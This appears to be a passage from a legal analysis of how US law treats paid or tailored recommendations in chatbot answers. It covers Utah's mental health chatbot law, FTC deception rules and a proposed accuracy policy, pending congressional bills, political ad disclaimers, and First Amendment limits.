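Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, H.B. 452, goes further. It prohibits a company from using what someone types to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise, or how to customise the way the advertisement is presented. The ban on customisation seems to include the wording. The law applies even if the company uses only the current conversation, but it makes an exception for advertising the chatbot itself. It covers a general assistant only if the company presents it as offering mental health support, or a reasonable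 person would believe that it does.

### Deception and the Federal Trade Commission

Federal law deals more directly with a paid recommendation inside a chatbot's answer. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their decisions, even if the company did not select an audience or use personal data.

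The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016), announced in December 2015, explains how the agency applies its test for deception to advertisements that look like something else. They can be deceptive even if every claim in them is true. For example, people expect a search engine to rank results by relevance, so ranking a result higher because someone paid for it is deceptive unless the payment is clearly disclosed.

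The same reasoning fits a chatbot that recommends a sponsor's pushchair as if the advice were its own. The statement also counts disparaging remarks about a competitor as advertising claims, which would help against a model that criticises one pushchair to sell another.

The FTC has dealt with imitation personal messages before. In a 1996 case, a bookseller had mailed people an advertisement that looked like a review torn from a magazine. It attached an apparently handwritten note with the recipient's first name and the words "Try this. It works! J."

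In its 2015 statement, the FTC recognises that advertisers can now tailor a message to the known preferences of individual consumers. If an advertiser targets a specific audience, the FTC considers how the ad's format would affect reasonable members of that audience. A message written for one person would have an audience of one, which raises the same problem as the average consumer standard in EU law.

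A footnote in the statement expressly leaves aside how companies collect and use the data. Tailoring therefore matters under the statement only if it makes an advertisement harder to recognise as an advertisement. If a model built a clearly labelled sales pitch around someone's divorce, using the divorce would not conflict with the statement.

Advertisers must also have a reasonable basis for objective claims before they publish them. Arnold & Porter's *How Brands Can Build FTC Compliance Into AI Marketing Campaigns* (2026) notes that this duty covers AI-generated content even when the brand did not write the words. This duty is hard to meet when a model writes a message for one customer, because that customer may be the first person to read it. The safest approach is to have the model choose from claims the company has already checked and vary only the style.

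The ban on unfair practices could in principle cover pressure on a vulnerable customer. The FTC would have to show that the practice was likely to cause substantial injury, that the customer could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh it. As under the EU's AI Act, this would be difficult to show for most ordinary purchases.

The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over advertising inside a chatbot's answers. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how their companion chatbots make money from user engagement and what they do with information from conversations. That inquiry was mainly about children. The agency has since set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose software could write product reviews. In *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, DiResta presents this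 as a move away from cases that might burden AI innovation.

### The proposed policy on steering answers

In July 2026 the FTC (2026) sought comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that secretly distort their systems' answers for ideological purposes. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the statement targets companies that deliberately put another objective ahead of accuracy without telling users, not ordinary errors. A company could avoid liability by prominently disclosing the practice, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

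That reasoning would apply to secretly steering answers towards a sponsor at least as well as it applies to ideology, although existing rules on hidden advertising already deal with payment. The proposed statement could matter more for a general assistant that favours a party without being paid, which the EU's political rules probably do not cover. A violation would be hard to prove because the FTC has no test for telling a deliberate distortion from an honest mistake, as PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* notes. The statement would also not be binding, and the FTC had apparently not adopted it by early December.

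In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF urge the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that developers' choices about what a model writes are protected speech, and that users have their own right to receive the results. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that the government may not correct what it considers an unbalanced mix of private opinions.

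They do not object to every disclosure. They think a duty to publish a model's system prompt (the standing instructions its operator gives it) might survive because the text already exists and nobody has to profess a belief. Such a duty would reveal an instruction to promote the Nimbus pushchair, but not a preference that the developer had trained into the model.

### Bills in Congress

The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act*, which Representative Seth Magaziner introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 August 2026, comes closest to addressing paid recommendations in chatbots. It would require operators of chatbots and AI search summaries who have more than 50,000 monthly users to disclose when a "commercial arrangement", meaning an exchange of money, data or another benefit, influences an answer.

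The disclosure duty would cover rankings, omissions, and answers to people who had not asked about a product. It would also cover any affiliate link, possibly including links that reach the chatbot from outside tools. The notice would have to appear with or before the paid content and remain if the user saved or shared the conversation. Users could ask whether payment had influenced any answer. People harmed by a violation could sue for their losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater.

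Payment triggers the bill's duty, so the bill avoids most of the disputes over targeting. It covers mentions of any "entity" as well as products, so it might apply to a campaign that paid for praise of its candidate. But an operator would not have to explain that the model chose its arguments to suit the user.

The Youth AI Privacy Act, one of two Senate bills that concern minors, would ban advertising to minors through chatbots. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it unanimously on 5 August 2026, according to *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), from Sen. Edward Markey's office.

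The *Youth AI Privacy Act One Pager* from Sen. Edward Markey's office describes another provision that would let chatbots personalise replies to minors only with recently collected data. This would restrict the replies themselves, whether or not anyone had paid for them. However, EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that the committee weakened or removed some of the bill's provisions, including individuals' right to sue.

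The CHATBOT Act, a narrower bill, would bar companies from using the personal data of known children or teenagers for targeted advertising, but would still let them show age-appropriate advertisements that used no personal information except age, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*.

None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

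### Disclaimers on political messages

Consumer law gives voters little protection from tailored political messages. Virginia's privacy act exempts nonprofit organisations, including political ones, and California's covers only for-profit businesses. The FTC's 2015 statement applies only to commercial speech.

When a political committee pays to place a message on another person's website, app or advertising platform, federal election rules require the message to identify who paid for it. A campaign that bought praise in a chatbot's answer would therefore need a disclaimer, even if only one voter saw the answer. A committee's own website also needs a disclaimer, and that requirement would presumably cover a chatbot on the site. The rules don't require a disclaimer for unpaid praise from a general assistant.

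A political committee's emails need a disclaimer only if it sends more than 500 "substantially similar" ones. Under the rules for paper mailings, letters count as similar even if they differ in details such as the recipient's name, occupation or location. But if a language model made a different argument to each of 100,000 voters, the committee could claim that no more than 500 of the emails were substantially similar. Counting each text separately could therefore remove a duty under US law, although it would add duties under the EU's rules on political advertising. Most campaigns would probably include the disclaimer anyway, since they want voters to know whom to support.

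More than half the states have laws on AI-made campaign content. Most target deception, typically a realistic image, recording or video of a candidate doing or saying something that never happened. An accurate email that a model writes to address one voter's worries is not deceptive in that sense. Even laws against deception can fail in court. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election content in October 2024 because it probably violated the First Amendment.

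### Whether a limit would survive the First Amendment

Courts would probably strike down a federal law that adopted the wide reading of the EU's rules and required campaigns to get a voter's consent before using personal data to write her a message. When the government restricts political speech because of its content, it must usually prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

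The Supreme Court has strongly protected political persuasion between individuals. In *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), it struck down Colorado's ban on paying people to collect petition signatures, partly because collecting them involves discussing politics with voters. Canvassers can also tailor their message to one person, for example by talking about childcare after seeing a pram in the hallway.

Drug companies were using records of what individual doctors prescribed to tailor sales pitches to them. Vermont prohibited this unless the doctor consented. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the Vermont law, even though it restricted only marketing, which normally receives less protection than political speech.

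The government would also need evidence of harm. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California lost its restrictions on violent video games partly because it could not prove that the games harmed children. The large British experiment would not help Congress much, because personal data added so little to the models' persuasive effect.

Congress could argue that a language model's text is not speech, but this argument is weak when a campaign instructs the model to write its messages. The campaign is then the speaker, just as it would be if it had hired a copywriter. The argument has some support in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

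Lawmakers could regulate the data used for targeting without singling out political messages. The Supreme Court struck down Vermont's law on prescription records partly because it let others use the same records for purposes other than marketing. The Court suggested that the state might have had a stronger case with a broader privacy rule that had few exceptions.

The law on automated telephone calls partly supports this reply. The federal ban on automated calls to mobile phones once had an exception for collecting government debts. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down that exception but left the ban in place for everyone, including campaigns. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under that law. A campaign therefore generally needs a person's consent before it calls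 her mobile phone with an AI voice, whatever the voice says.

A general limit on using sensitive data, like Maryland's but extended to political opinions and to campaigns, would therefore have a better chance than a limit on tailored political messages. It could still fail when applied to the voter records that campaigns have used for decades.

Disclosure rules are easier to defend than limits on political speech. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld disclaimer rules for political advertisements while striking down limits on corporate spending. Congress might therefore be able to require a short factual notice that a language model wrote the message using the voter's age and address.

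A public archive of such messages would face more legal risk if the law required other companies to publish it. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court blocked Maryland from requiring several news organisations to publish records of the political advertisements on their websites. The court limited its decision to those organisations, so it is unclear whether a chatbot company could avoid a similar duty.
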